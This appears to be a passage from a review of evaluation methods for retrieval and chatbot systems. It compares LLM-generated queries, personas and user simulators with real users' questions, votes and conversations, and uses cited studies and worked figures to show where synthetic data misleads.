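Even the score of 0.545 on the students' questions is weak evidence that the search works. A program that answered every question with the five pages students needed most would also score 0.545. The same approach would score only 0.233 on the generated questions. Nobody could have picked the five pages with confidence before seeing the students' questions, but the comparison shows how much a score can depend on many questions needing the same few pages.

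The generated questions came from one tool's default settings, so a more careful generator might have done better. DataMorgana, the tool from Filice and colleagues, has an attribute value for search queries of fewer than seven words and another for questions that avoid the document's own terms. Its example of the second asks how much water runs through the Amazon when the document gives the river's "average discharge".

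The student questions also have a weakness, because they came from a survey and not from logs. Kucia and Gawlik suspect that people put less effort into a survey than into a chat, which would make the questions too short. But at Airbnb, survey answers were longer than real queries, so it is hard to know in advance whether survey questions will be too short or too long.

### Questions that no document answers

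Hit@5 leaves out the 157 student questions (49%) that had no single source. Some depended on the student's own circumstances, some needed live data, and others were too vague to match to a page. These questions were especially common in the topics students asked about most. Only 47% of questions about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabi and electives had a single source.

The best search method put a matching page in the top five for only 28% of all 322 questions. A chatbot can still respond usefully to the 157 questions without a source by asking what the student means, linking to the live timetable or referring the student to staff. But questions written from documents always have a source, so they can't test whether a chatbot does any of this.

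Unanswerable questions are common in web search too. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes MS MARCO, a collection built from a million queries to Microsoft's Bing. Microsoft had kept only queries that a short passage seemed likely to answer, but annotators still could not answer about 35% of them from the ten passages they received for each.

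Leaving out such questions can make the wrong system look better. In an invented example, System A correctly answers 85% of answerable questions but never declines to answer, while System B correctly answers 80% and handles 70% of the others properly. On generated questions that are all answerable, A scores 85% and B scores 80%. On the Warsaw students' mix of 51% answerable and 49% other questions, A scores about 43% and B about 75%. Any benchmark with only answerable questions fails to measure how systems handle the rest.

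Unanswerable questions are hard to generate on purpose, because a question that one document doesn't answer might be answered by another. Filice and colleagues left out unanswerable questions when they reproduced an earlier generator, because they couldn't rule that out in a large collection.

In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline that generates six categories of unanswerable request for any document collection. They found that the embedding model, search method, language model and prompt all affected the balance between answering the answerable requests and rejecting the rest. They acknowledge that their requests could better reflect the complexity of real ones. A developer would also need real questions to find out how common each category is.

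### Rewriting queries for a Danish encyclopedia

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied how often a language model should rewrite a query before the search. They had access to search logs and examined the RAG system of the Danish national encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. The system declines to answer when its search finds nothing.

HyDE, a query-rewriting method, has a model write an imaginary answer and then looks for passages with a similar meaning. It found documents for 86.4% of real queries, compared with 72.2% for hybrid search without rewriting. But producing an answer took 96 seconds with HyDE and 37 seconds with hybrid search.

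The researchers compared 1,000 real queries with three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from articles, with real queries in its prompt as examples of style. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote each query once as keywords and once as a conversational question.

| | Real | First generated set | Keyword version | Conversational version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 7.0 words | 21.5 words | 6.5 words | 14.4 words |
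| One word | 8.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |

The first generated queries were three times as long as the real ones, even though the generator was given real examples. The keyword version came close to the average length of real queries but varied less in length. Its prompt asked for five to ten words, while real users typed anything from a single word to a long question.

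Hussain and Nielbo conclude that over 90% of the synthetic queries appeared to need rewriting, while only 27.8% of real queries needed it under the encyclopedia's policy. The two figures measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing. The 90% seems to come from the share of synthetic queries for which HyDE found something, which was 93% to 95%, and hybrid search would have found documents for many of those too. Under the rule used for real queries, between 21% and 38% of the synthetic queries needed rewriting, depending on the set, a range that includes the figure for real queries.

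Another of their measures allows a fairer comparison. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5, and a refusal for lack of documents counted as 1. The researchers selected the queries where the best and worst of five search methods scored at least 1.5 points apart, and noted whether the best method involved rewriting. If methods tied, the cheapest counted as best.

| | Real | First generated set | Keyword version | Conversational version |
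|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for which the method mattered, per 1,000 | 609 | 542 | 630 | 425 |
| Rewriting was best, among those queries | 52.4% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% |
| Rewriting was best, as a share of all queries | 32% | 42% | 45% | 27% |

Among queries where the choice of method mattered, rewriting was best more often in all three synthetic sets than in the real queries. As a share of all queries, two of the synthetic sets overstated the need for rewriting by 10 to 13 percentage points, and the conversational set understated it by 5. The gap is therefore much smaller than the one between 90% and 27.8%, and its direction depends on the style of the queries.

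Matching the length of real queries did not remove the gap. HyDE found documents for a larger share of queries than hybrid search did, by 32.9 percentage points on the keyword queries and 14.2 points on the real ones. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the difference to vocabulary. A real user names a topic, such as "human anatomy", and hybrid search can often match it directly to an article. A typical keyword query describes its subject in several words, such as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", and the right article may not contain all of them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the vocabulary alone.

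The synthetic queries could also have led the encyclopedia to choose a worse system. Hussain and Nielbo compared using HyDE on every query with using a cascade that starts with hybrid search and rewrites the query only if the search finds nothing. The table shows average answer scores.

| Queries | HyDE on every query | Rewriting only when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.94 | 4.08 |
| First generated set | 4.61 | 4.56 |
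| Keyword version | 4.61 | 4.47 |
| Conversational version | 4.61 | 4.62 |

Rewriting every query as an imaginary answer (HyDE) scored higher on two of the three synthetic sets, but for real users it gave worse answers and took 96 seconds instead of 66. Rewriting can do harm because a search with the imaginary answer may miss an article that the original words would have found. Among the 722 real queries for which hybrid search found documents, HyDE lowered the answer's score in 21.2% of cases and raised it in 19.3%. On average, the drops were two points and the gains 1.3 points.

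The 27.8% figure depends on counting any document as a success. If the documents had to score at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, hybrid search would have failed on 43.1% of real queries.

Hussain and Nielbo also trained classifiers to choose a search method from the query alone. About 72% of the labeled queries were synthetic, and the best classifier sent over 90% of 5,000 new real queries to HyDE. Retraining on real queries helped only a little, as 13.4% then went to a method without rewriting. Synthetic training data was therefore not the main problem. Whether a query needs rewriting depends on what the encyclopedia contains, which can't be determined from the query alone.

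Keyword search helped with real queries in Denmark but not in Warsaw. Adding it to dense search raised the share of real Danish queries with documents from 62.6% to 72.2%. One likely reason is that the Danish encyclopedia's users often type the name of something that has its own article, while a Warsaw query such as "Session end date?" may share few words with the academic calendar. Knowing that users write short queries is therefore not enough for a team to choose a search method.

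### Absolute scores and rankings

Researchers often accept generated queries if they produce the same ranking of search systems as real queries. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026), for example, applies this test to queries in which people describe something whose name they can't remember. Generated queries can pass the test even if every system scores higher on them than on real queries.

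The 2023 deep learning track of TREC, a series of shared tests for search systems, let researchers compare both scores and rankings. Teams submitted 35 runs, each the output of one search system, and human assessors judged the results for real Bing queries and for queries written by GPT-4 or T5, a smaller model. Craswell and colleagues report that the rankings from real and synthetic queries had a Kendall's τ, another kind of rank correlation, of 0.85. This means that about 92% of pairs of runs were in the same order in both rankings.

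Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, analyzed the same data and concluded that synthetic data can distort absolute scores considerably but affects rankings less. They scored systems with NDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear nearer the top. After adjusting for query length, difficulty and other factors, they found that systems scored 0.059 higher on queries from GPT-4 than on other queries. Replacing the human assessors with GPT-4 raised scores by 0.207. If a team generates both the queries and the judgments, the judgments may therefore inflate its results more than the queries do.

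GPT-4's queries may also favor systems that use GPT models. Rahmani and colleagues found that such systems consistently benefited, while Craswell and colleagues saw only a slight advantage and no clear effect on the ranking. An earlier analysis, *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), reported little or no bias toward systems based on language models. The evidence is limited because the final test had only 18 queries from GPT-4, 13 from T5 and 51 from real users.

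The two later analyses also disagree about T5. Craswell and colleagues selected T5 queries that matched real queries in length and in the number of words shared with the relevant passage, and found them harder than the real ones. Rahmani and colleagues describe the queries from both models as easier.

There are two reasons not to rely too much on the τ of 0.85. First, the assessors kept only 31 of the 97 synthetic queries, discarding those that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant results. They filtered the real queries the same way. A team that skips this filtering may get a less accurate ranking. Second, the runs varied widely in quality, with average NDCG from 0.24 to 0.70. Most sets of queries would rank a very good system above a very poor one, but developers usually have to choose between systems much closer in quality, like the three in Warsaw.

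Agreement also depends on how the systems differ. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared RAG systems on four collections, with about 100 human and 100 synthetic questions for each. Two of the human sets came from employees' questions to assistants at the software company Pega. When the systems differed only in their search settings, the rankings from human and synthetic questions agreed fairly well, with an average τ of 0.67 to 0.84 on three standard measures of answer accuracy. When the systems used different language models, the rankings often disagreed and sometimes reversed.

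The search settings mainly changed how many passages the answering model received, and more passages generally helped with both kinds of question. Language models differ in more ways, including style. GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also wrote the synthetic questions, which may have given it an advantage. Each comparison involved only four or five systems, so a single swap in the ranking could change τ considerably. Still, the pattern fits the Warsaw result, where keyword search helped with some wordings and not others.

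van Elburg and colleagues likewise found that systems scored higher on synthetic questions than on human ones. A single passage was usually enough to answer a synthetic question, while most of the human sets showed a clear disadvantage for a system that retrieved only one.

An improvement on generated queries can also disappear on real ones. In *Negative Data Mining for Contrastive Learning in Dense Retrieval at IKEA.com*, Agapaki and Gill (2026) had a language model write product searches from attributes such as color, material and size. They then trained IKEA's search model to reject near misses, such as a black sofa for the query "white sofa". On 70 generated test queries, the share of relevant products that appeared in the first ten results rose from 44.9% to 49.1%. On 100 real queries, it stayed at 41.2%.

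The generated queries were much narrower than the real ones, matching 1.7 product categories on average compared with 12.5. Someone who types "sofa" will accept many products, so a model trained to reject near misses may reject some that the shopper would like. Adding more generated queries to the training data lowered the result on real queries to between 38.3% and 39.8%.

The new model put more products from the right categories in the first ten results, by 4.3 points on synthetic queries and 2.6 points on real ones. But a two-week trial on the live site found no significant difference in how often shoppers clicked on products or added them to their carts. The trial could have missed a benefit, because it covered only searches of three or more words, and many searches end without a click however good the results are.

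The real test queries at IKEA weren't representative either, because Agapaki and Gill sampled only searches with attributes or product names. This left out searches for a category alone, such as "desk", which made up 44.7% of the distinct queries in the logs.

### The case for generated questions

Kucia and Gawlik defend generated questions as a way to test coverage. Their generated set drew on at least 112 sources that none of the students' questions needed. For example, if the page about disability support were missing from the index, the few students who needed it would be badly served, but a survey of 89 students might never reveal the problem. A generator that works through the whole collection is likely to expose it.

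They recommend using generated questions to check that the search can reach every part of the collection, then using 50 to 100 questions from intended users to choose the search method. A sample of 100 questions measures Hit@5 to within about ten percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a 30-point drop like the one in Warsaw, but usually not to choose between search methods that perform about equally well.

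Generated questions can also cover every document and still miss some of what users need. The 1,851 generated questions included none in the academic calendar category, which made up 7.5% of the students' questions. Generating more in the same way would probably not have filled this gap, because 165 of the generated questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set, and the rest mostly covered more documents.

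## Invented American voters and the bias in generated personas

The generators in the search experiments mostly wrote questions from documents, but many others write from personas, as with the demographic prompt for car searches. A persona is a collection of attributes, so a skew in a set of personas carries over to whatever a model writes from them. If nearly all the personas for a health assistant are cheerful people with good jobs, few of the queries will be about making a prescription last until payday, even if the generator follows every persona faithfully.

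This kind of skew is hard to measure in queries because nobody publishes an official count of what people ask, but elections do have official counts. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models vote as invented Americans and compared the totals with the real results.

### Four descriptions of one voter

Li and colleagues compared four kinds of persona, which differ in how much of the person a language model wrote. The woman in this table is invented:

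| Kind of persona | Who supplies the content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled facts | A program, from census data | Woman, 58, white, lives in Ohio |
| Objective fields added | A model fills in checkable facts | Office manager, earns $46,000, divorced, two adult children |
| Subjective fields added | A model fills in character and opinions | Outgoing, values community, worries about the climate, politically moderate |
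| Free description | A model writes in its own words | "Linda is a warm presence in her neighborhood who loves her garden and wants to leave a better world to her grandchildren." |

The program draws the sampled facts from joint census data, so combinations of them occur about as often as in the population. The fields come from a template in *PERSONA* (2024), an earlier collection of invented Americans.

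Each addition to the example is plausible by itself, since many 58-year-old women in Ohio garden and worry about the climate. It becomes a problem if the model gives most of the other Ohioans similar gardens and worries.

### From sampled facts to a Democratic sweep

Li and colleagues generated about a million personas with six open models, using 1,000 per state to simulate the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They also asked the personas roughly 500 questions from opinion surveys.

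They scored the survey answers for alignment, which is one minus the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times how far they move along the scale. Suppose real people split 40/30/30 between "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and the ends of the scale are 1 apart. If the personas split 10/30/60, 30% of the answers have to move the full length of the scale, so the score is 0.70. If the personas split 40/0/60, 30% of the answers have to move half that length, so the score is 0.85. JS divergence does not depend on the order of the answers.

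With two possible answers, the distance is the difference in shares. A simulation that gives a candidate 53% of a two-way vote instead of the actual 48% would score 0.95 but predict the wrong winner.

As the models wrote more of each persona, the simulated votes drifted away from the real results, usually toward the Democrats. In one simulation of the 2024 election, every state went Democratic, including Wyoming, where Donald Trump won about 72% of the vote. In a sample of 1,000, chance alone would move a state's result by only about three percentage points either way. Yi-34B leaned to the right instead, so the direction of the drift depends on the model.

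Census data describe residents, and many residents don't vote. Even perfect personas of residents would therefore not match the election result exactly. But this mismatch affects all four kinds of persona, so it doesn't explain why the votes moved as the models wrote more.

The drift also affected choices with no party label. Simulated people increasingly preferred greener cars, liberal arts degrees and artistic films. A developer who checked only a persona set's political balance could easily miss this, although it would matter more than votes to a car marketplace or a film service.

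Longer personas were also more positive in tone. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same positive tendency in *A Tale of Two Identities*, which compared model-written personas with self-descriptions by 126 people. On a measure of positive sentiment, the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and the Hispanic participants' self-descriptions 0.48. The models also tended to use words such as "heritage", "vibrant" and "abuela", while the participants wrote more about work, time and things they liked.

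Leaving troubles out of personas may harm the generated queries more than leaving out Republicans. People often write to a health assistant because something is wrong, and a persona whose life is going well provides little material for a query.

### Bias in writing a persona and bias in answering as one

Simulated votes can go wrong because the model that writes the personas invents too many people of one type, or because the model that answers misjudges how such people would vote. When personas contain only sampled facts, the only bias left is the answering model's, so the further drift with model-written personas must come from the text the writing model added.

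Li and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model answered as personas that another had written. The drift appeared in these runs too, which helps rule out the explanation that a model merely responds to its own style. The runs don't completely separate the two biases, because models learn from similar data and several could overreact to the same phrase about caring for the community.

Counting the attributes that a model invents isolates the writing bias, because nobody has to answer anything. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked for a person to fit each one. The models had to supply the person's gender, race, religion and politics themselves. Two of the models produced these populations from the same questionnaires:

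| Share of personas | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 25.7% | 90.8% |
| White | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Agnostic | 84.7% | 91.1% |
| Politically centrist | 64.5% | 75.1% |
| Conservative | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The questionnaires can't justify both gender shares. A model generated them by imitating a group of young people, 79% of them female, so some skew toward the young is expected. But nothing in a personality test implies that almost none of the personas should be conservative.

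The invented attributes were also correlated. When Amidei and colleagues changed the questionnaire answers to give the highest possible score for the trait psychoticism, the share of non-binary people among GPT-4o's personas rose from 29% to 89%. A team that varies personality to get a wider range of queries could therefore accidentally change the gender mix.

Personas built from real people isolate the answering bias. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two open models the attributes of Americans who had answered the World Values Survey and had the models predict their answers. Across more than 70,000 answers, adding personas did not clearly improve the predictions overall and often made them worse. Predictions for most questions hardly changed, and the errors that personas introduced were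 concentrated in a few questions and among underrepresented groups.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, suggest how the two biases could add up. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and compared each persona's answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondent's own. The persona's attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in the real answers. On the same scale, the figure was 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 47% for GPT-5-mini's.

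Real people often give answers that are untypical for their profile, but the models rarely did. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for a profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the real person's answer. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's.

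That study used values from real people, whereas a model wrote the values in Li and colleagues' subjective personas. If an answering model gives values far more weight than people do, a small bias in the written values can produce a large bias in the votes. Neither study directly tested this combination, but it is consistent with the drift.

Writing a query for a persona is much like answering a survey as that persona, since the model must guess what the person would say. A team can reduce the writing bias by leaving out fields that the query doesn't need, but that won't stop the generator from treating the remaining fields as if they fully determined what the person would say.

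### Opinions that fit together too well

Personas can match the public on every question and still be unlike real people, because their answers to different questions are too strongly related. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, on 52 attitude questions.

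They measured how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying score could explain. Among people this share is limited, since someone can oppose gun control, support abortion rights and have no settled view on taxes. Among the personas it was considerably larger. Demographic traits explained much more of this consistency across issues for the models than for people, and the personas largely lacked the weaker patterns of opinion that don't follow the main divide.

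Suchecki and Florès found something similar in Europe. By their measure, the real answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and the synthetic answers along about five.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that evaluators should count it as a failure when generated results have a cleaner structure than human ones, even though such neat results can look like a success.

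Linking attributes too tightly is the opposite error from drawing each one separately. In the earlier table of roles and completeness, 6 of the 20 real queries from clinicians were partial or bare. An overly consistent generator might have every clinician write precise queries, and the test set would leave out the nurse who types three words at the end of a shift.

More personal detail helps, but not always enough. Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics, then tried to reproduce the answers with models. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating each person from demographics produced roughly three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model for the overall distribution directly. The personas converged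 on stereotyped answers. Adding transcripts of interviews with the real people halved the loss of variety, but the results were still worse than when the model estimated the overall distribution directly.

The error fell more, by 35% to 48%, when the researchers asked for a probability for each possible answer instead of one definite answer per persona. No simulation method did as well as a second sample of people. Prolific has an interest in that conclusion because it earns its money from human samples, but the ranking of the simulation methods doesn't obviously benefit the company.

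The method that reproduced the distribution of answers worst was among the best at identifying the most popular answer. A persona set that predicts the most popular answer correctly may therefore still estimate poorly how many people disagree with it.

Query generators could also use probabilities. A developer could ask a model how likely a retired caregiver is to give complete, partial or bare information, then have a program sample from those probabilities, instead of asking for the one query such a person would type. This would keep some untypical caregivers in the set. The model's probabilities could still be wrong, and the Prolific researchers tested survey answers, not queries.

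### Personas drawn from official statistics

One remedy is to take as many attributes as possible from official statistics. *PERSONA* used the Census Bureau's records of individual survey responses, because the standard published tables show little about how attributes combine. GPT-4 then removed about 8.5% of the resulting profiles as inconsistent, which risks losing rare cases, just as using a model to filter attribute combinations does.

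The chipmaker NVIDIA has done this on a larger scale. Its *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) presents six million American personas, checked against census distributions, and the wider collection covers ten countries or regions. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes the method, in which a statistical model draws each person's basic facts from selected joint distributions in census tables. The pipeline adds personality scores, and then a language model expands the facts and scores into a profile and writes personas for particular contexts. A language model used alone failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages.

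Developers already use these personas to generate training data and tests, including simulated users of software tools. The personas are clearly better than letting a language model invent everyone's age and job, but only the combinations of attributes that the statistical model includes are drawn from the census.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared NVIDIA's million Korean personas with official figures. Age, sex and province matched closely, with an average error of 0.06 percentage points for the provinces. Combinations involving work did not:

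| Group | Korean personas | Reference figure |
|---|---|---|
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 40.2% | 83.0% |
| Young men on active military service | 1.1% | 26–29% |

NVIDIA states in the set's documentation that sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently, so errors in these combinations are to be expected. The reference figures don't all cover exactly the same people as the personas. The graduate survey, for instance, dates from 2018 and includes only people with four-year degrees. Bae considers the largest gaps too wide for such differences to explain.

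The American set has the same weakness in places. Women made up about half of its construction laborers, 46.5 points above the real figure of about 4%. Their share of customer service representatives was 26 points too low. The French set passed on all six groups of occupations that Bae compared with labor-force figures, so a developer has to check the particular set and the combinations of attributes that matter for the product.

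Even the right target for the personas can be unclear. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) examines the same Korean personas and points out that the resident register and the census count people on different bases. The measured error depends on which one is used as the reference, and on its date.

Correct basic facts also don't guarantee that what the language model adds will be accurate. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the sampled facts came from census data too, and the drift appeared as models added to them. NVIDIA's pipeline uses different models and gives them personality scores, so its personas may drift less, but a match on age and region doesn't show whether they do.

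### A country's adults and a product's users

Even a persona set that matched the whole country in every respect would not match the people who use a given product. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT, and the share varied greatly by age. The table combines Pew's figures with a rough age breakdown of the adult population to estimate the ages of ChatGPT's American users.

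| Age | Use ChatGPT | Approximate share of adults | Estimated share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 20% | 28% |
| 30–49 | 55% | 33% | 42% |
| 50–64 | 37% | 24% | 20% |
| 65 and over | 19% | 23% | 10% |

A persona set that matched the nation would have more than twice the share of people over 65 that ChatGPT's user base has. In the same survey, 24% of adults used Gemini and 6% used Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). These smaller groups may not resemble ChatGPT's users.

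The mix of users also changes quickly. The share of people over 65 who use ChatGPT rose from 10% to 19% in a year, though Pew changed the wording of its question between the two surveys. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also describes growth beyond the early adopters.

In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 persona studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that many did not properly specify whom the personas were meant to represent. The intended population matters because a national set of personas is suitable for testing how a public service would treat every resident, including those who have never tried a chatbot, but not for estimating how often today's users get a bad answer.

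Matching the personas to the users would still not be enough, because some users send far more messages than others. Users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of ChatGPT messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That figure isn't limited to the United States, but it is far above the 28% in the table for everyone under 30.

Developers can correct for age if they know their users' ages, but the attributes that shape a query most are harder to correct for because no census records them. The same woman may ask the health assistant a detailed question about her own knee one day and a four-word question about her mother's tablets the next. If one user in ten has a chronic illness and writes ten times as often as everyone else, that group will send more than half of the queries.

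## Simulated chatbot users compared with real ones

Single queries can't test how an assistant handles follow-up messages. Someone using a health assistant, for instance, may type four words, read the answer and only then mention the tablets her mother already takes. Developers therefore also use user simulators, which are language models that play the user through a whole conversation. A simulator can make every mistake a query generator can, and it can also react unrealistically to the assistant's answers, for example by remaining cheerful after five bad ones.

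*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 simulators with real users, using only English conversations about coding and writing. The real conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations between people and ChatGPT. Its users reached ChatGPT through a chatbot page on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, so programmers are probably overrepresented.

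### From a real conversation to a simulated one

The researchers took 5,000 conversations in which the user wanted working code and 5,000 in which the user wanted a piece of writing. Their method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o summarizes the user's goal in each real conversation.
2. The simulator receives the goal and talks to an assistant, Qwen3.5-122B, until it signals that it has what it wanted or the conversation reaches a maximum length.
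3. A language model describes the user's behavior in every real and simulated conversation, leaving out the topic.
4. A second model converts each description to an embedding.
5. A clustering algorithm sorts the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 clusters of similar behavior.
6. The researchers compare each cluster's share of the real conversations with its share of the simulated ones.

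The descriptions cover six facets. Four concern the whole conversation: how the user makes requests, how they respond to the assistant, what background they give and when, and their style. The other two label the function of each message, such as requesting, rejecting or thanking, using two established schemes.

Because the descriptions omit the topic, a curt order for a sorting function and a curt order for a cover letter can fall into the same cluster. To check the clusters, 15 graduate students picked the odd one out of sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The clusters therefore group similar descriptions, but the students didn't see the conversations, so they couldn't judge whether the descriptions were accurate.

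### Missed and invented behavior

A simulator can miss things that real users do, or produce things that they rarely do. Computing KL divergence in both directions helps to separate these errors, because each direction weights clusters by their shares in the reference distribution. When real users are the reference, clusters that are common among them but rare in the simulation count heavily, and the reverse holds when the simulator is the reference.

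The example below uses invented shares for three kinds of behavior. Simulator A hardly ever writes terse orders, while Simulator B thanks the assistant far too often.

| | Terse orders | Detailed requests | Warm thanks | KL, real users as reference | KL, simulator as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 50% | 45% | 5% | | |
| Simulator A | 5% | 90% | 5% | 1.21 bits | 0.73 bits |
| Simulator B | 25% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 0.78 bits | 1.31 bits |

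Neither figure fully isolates one error, because the shares must add up to 100% and too much of one behavior lowers the combined share of the others.

The two KL directions usually gave similar results. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.260 with real users as the reference and 0.256 with the simulator, so it seems to miss about as much as it invents. But Mehri and colleagues smoothed the shares to keep KL finite, and the published KL values are too low to be consistent with their JS values under the standard formulas. Heavy smoothing could explain this, and it would also make the two directions look more alike than they are.

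Mehri and colleagues looked for terms that distinguished clusters dominated by real users, clusters dominated by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and balanced clusters. On coding, Gemini reproduced users who ask for alternatives, reject a solution or point out an error. It failed to reproduce terse, authoritative users who treat the chatbot as a tool, and it added enthusiasm, gratitude, greetings and farewells.

### How far the simulators were from real users

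As a baseline for how much real users differ from each other, the researchers paired each conversation with one by a different WildChat user who had a similar goal. The table shows JS divergences for this baseline and some of the simulators.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users compared with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
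| humanlm-opinion (trained as a simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained as a simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

These values appear to use natural logarithms, which would make the maximum 0.693 instead of 1. If so, Gemini's figures are about 0.35 and 0.67 bits. They are nine times the baseline on coding and 23 times on writing.

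Some of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. WildChat's users talked to ChatGPT while the simulators talked to Qwen, and people adapt to the assistant they're using. The baseline doesn't include this effect, because both groups of real users talked to ChatGPT. Comparisons among the simulators are fairer, since they all talked to Qwen.

Larger models weren't reliably better at simulating users. Divergence fell steadily with size in the Gemma and gpt-oss families, but Llama's 8-billion-parameter model was closer to real users than its 70-billion-parameter one on both tasks. The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may contribute to the divergence. On the writing task, a small Qwen model's divergence was 0.557 before this training and 0.609 after it, but this is only one model on one task.

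The two specially trained simulators have 8 billion parameters each, yet humanlm-opinion matched the best general models on coding, and UserLM-8b came closest to real users on writing. However, UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test conversations, so its result may overstate how closely it resembles real users.

Choosing at random between two simulators for each conversation can also narrow the gap. A mix of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had a divergence of 0.226 on coding and 0.459 on writing, slightly better than either alone. Mixing works when the simulators err in different ways. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma's 31-billion-parameter model raised the coding divergence from 0.297 to 0.346. Many simulators also behave much like each other, with a divergence below 0.10 in 30% of the pairwise comparisons. Testing a chatbot with several simulators may therefore reveal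 little more than testing it with one.

### Why comparing raw text hides the gap

When Mehri and colleagues skipped the descriptions and embedded the conversations themselves, the simulators looked far more realistic:

| Text compared, coding | GPT-5.4 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | 0.054 | 0.170 |
| The user's messages only | 0.070 | 0.160 |
| Descriptions of behavior | 0.248 | 0.349 |

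Embeddings of raw text largely reflect its subject. Each simulator worked from the goals of real users, so if a real user wanted a web scraper, the simulated user did too. The two sets therefore match in subject almost by design, and their clusters can look alike even if one user writes "fix it" and the other writes a paragraph ending in thanks. Embedding whole conversations makes the match closer because it adds the assistant's long answers about the same subject.

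Comparing raw text instead of behavior also changed the ranking of the simulators. On coding, UserLM-8b was the furthest of the 24 simulators from real users when the researchers compared whole conversations, but the seventh closest when they compared behavior. A team that checks generated conversations with ordinary text embeddings could therefore choose the wrong simulator as well as overestimate its realism.

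The descriptions also have a weakness in one of the two schemes that label each message's function. Its baseline divergence was 0.321, more than ten times the baseline for the facets combined. Mehri and colleagues note that simulators' KL on this facet was higher with real users as the reference, and conclude that simulators miss some of the variety in what people do. But on coding, comparing two groups of real users gave an asymmetry in the same direction (0.630 versus 0.414), so the method itself may produce much of this pattern.

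### What users leave out and when they supply it

Two of the facets concern information completeness. The description of requests covers whether the first message leaves out things the user clarifies later. The description of context covers whether the user gives all the relevant background, and whether they add later details unprompted or in answer to a question. The table compares these facets with style, using JS divergences on coding.

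| Facet | Real users compared with other real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| Context | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| Style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.356 |

Simulators came closer to real users in what they disclosed than in how they wrote, but the gap was still well above the baseline. The instructions told simulators to split information across turns instead of giving everything at the start. This may have helped, but it may also have hurt, because a simulator that always splits its request can't represent people who paste in everything at once, as a programmer might with a whole file and its error message. Some real users seem to do this, since "highly exhaustive" is one of the terms typical of the real users that Gemini missed.

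Both facets mix completeness with other behavior, and Mehri and colleagues don't report how often real users left out something important. Developers who need the shares of complete, partial and bare queries therefore can't get them from this study.

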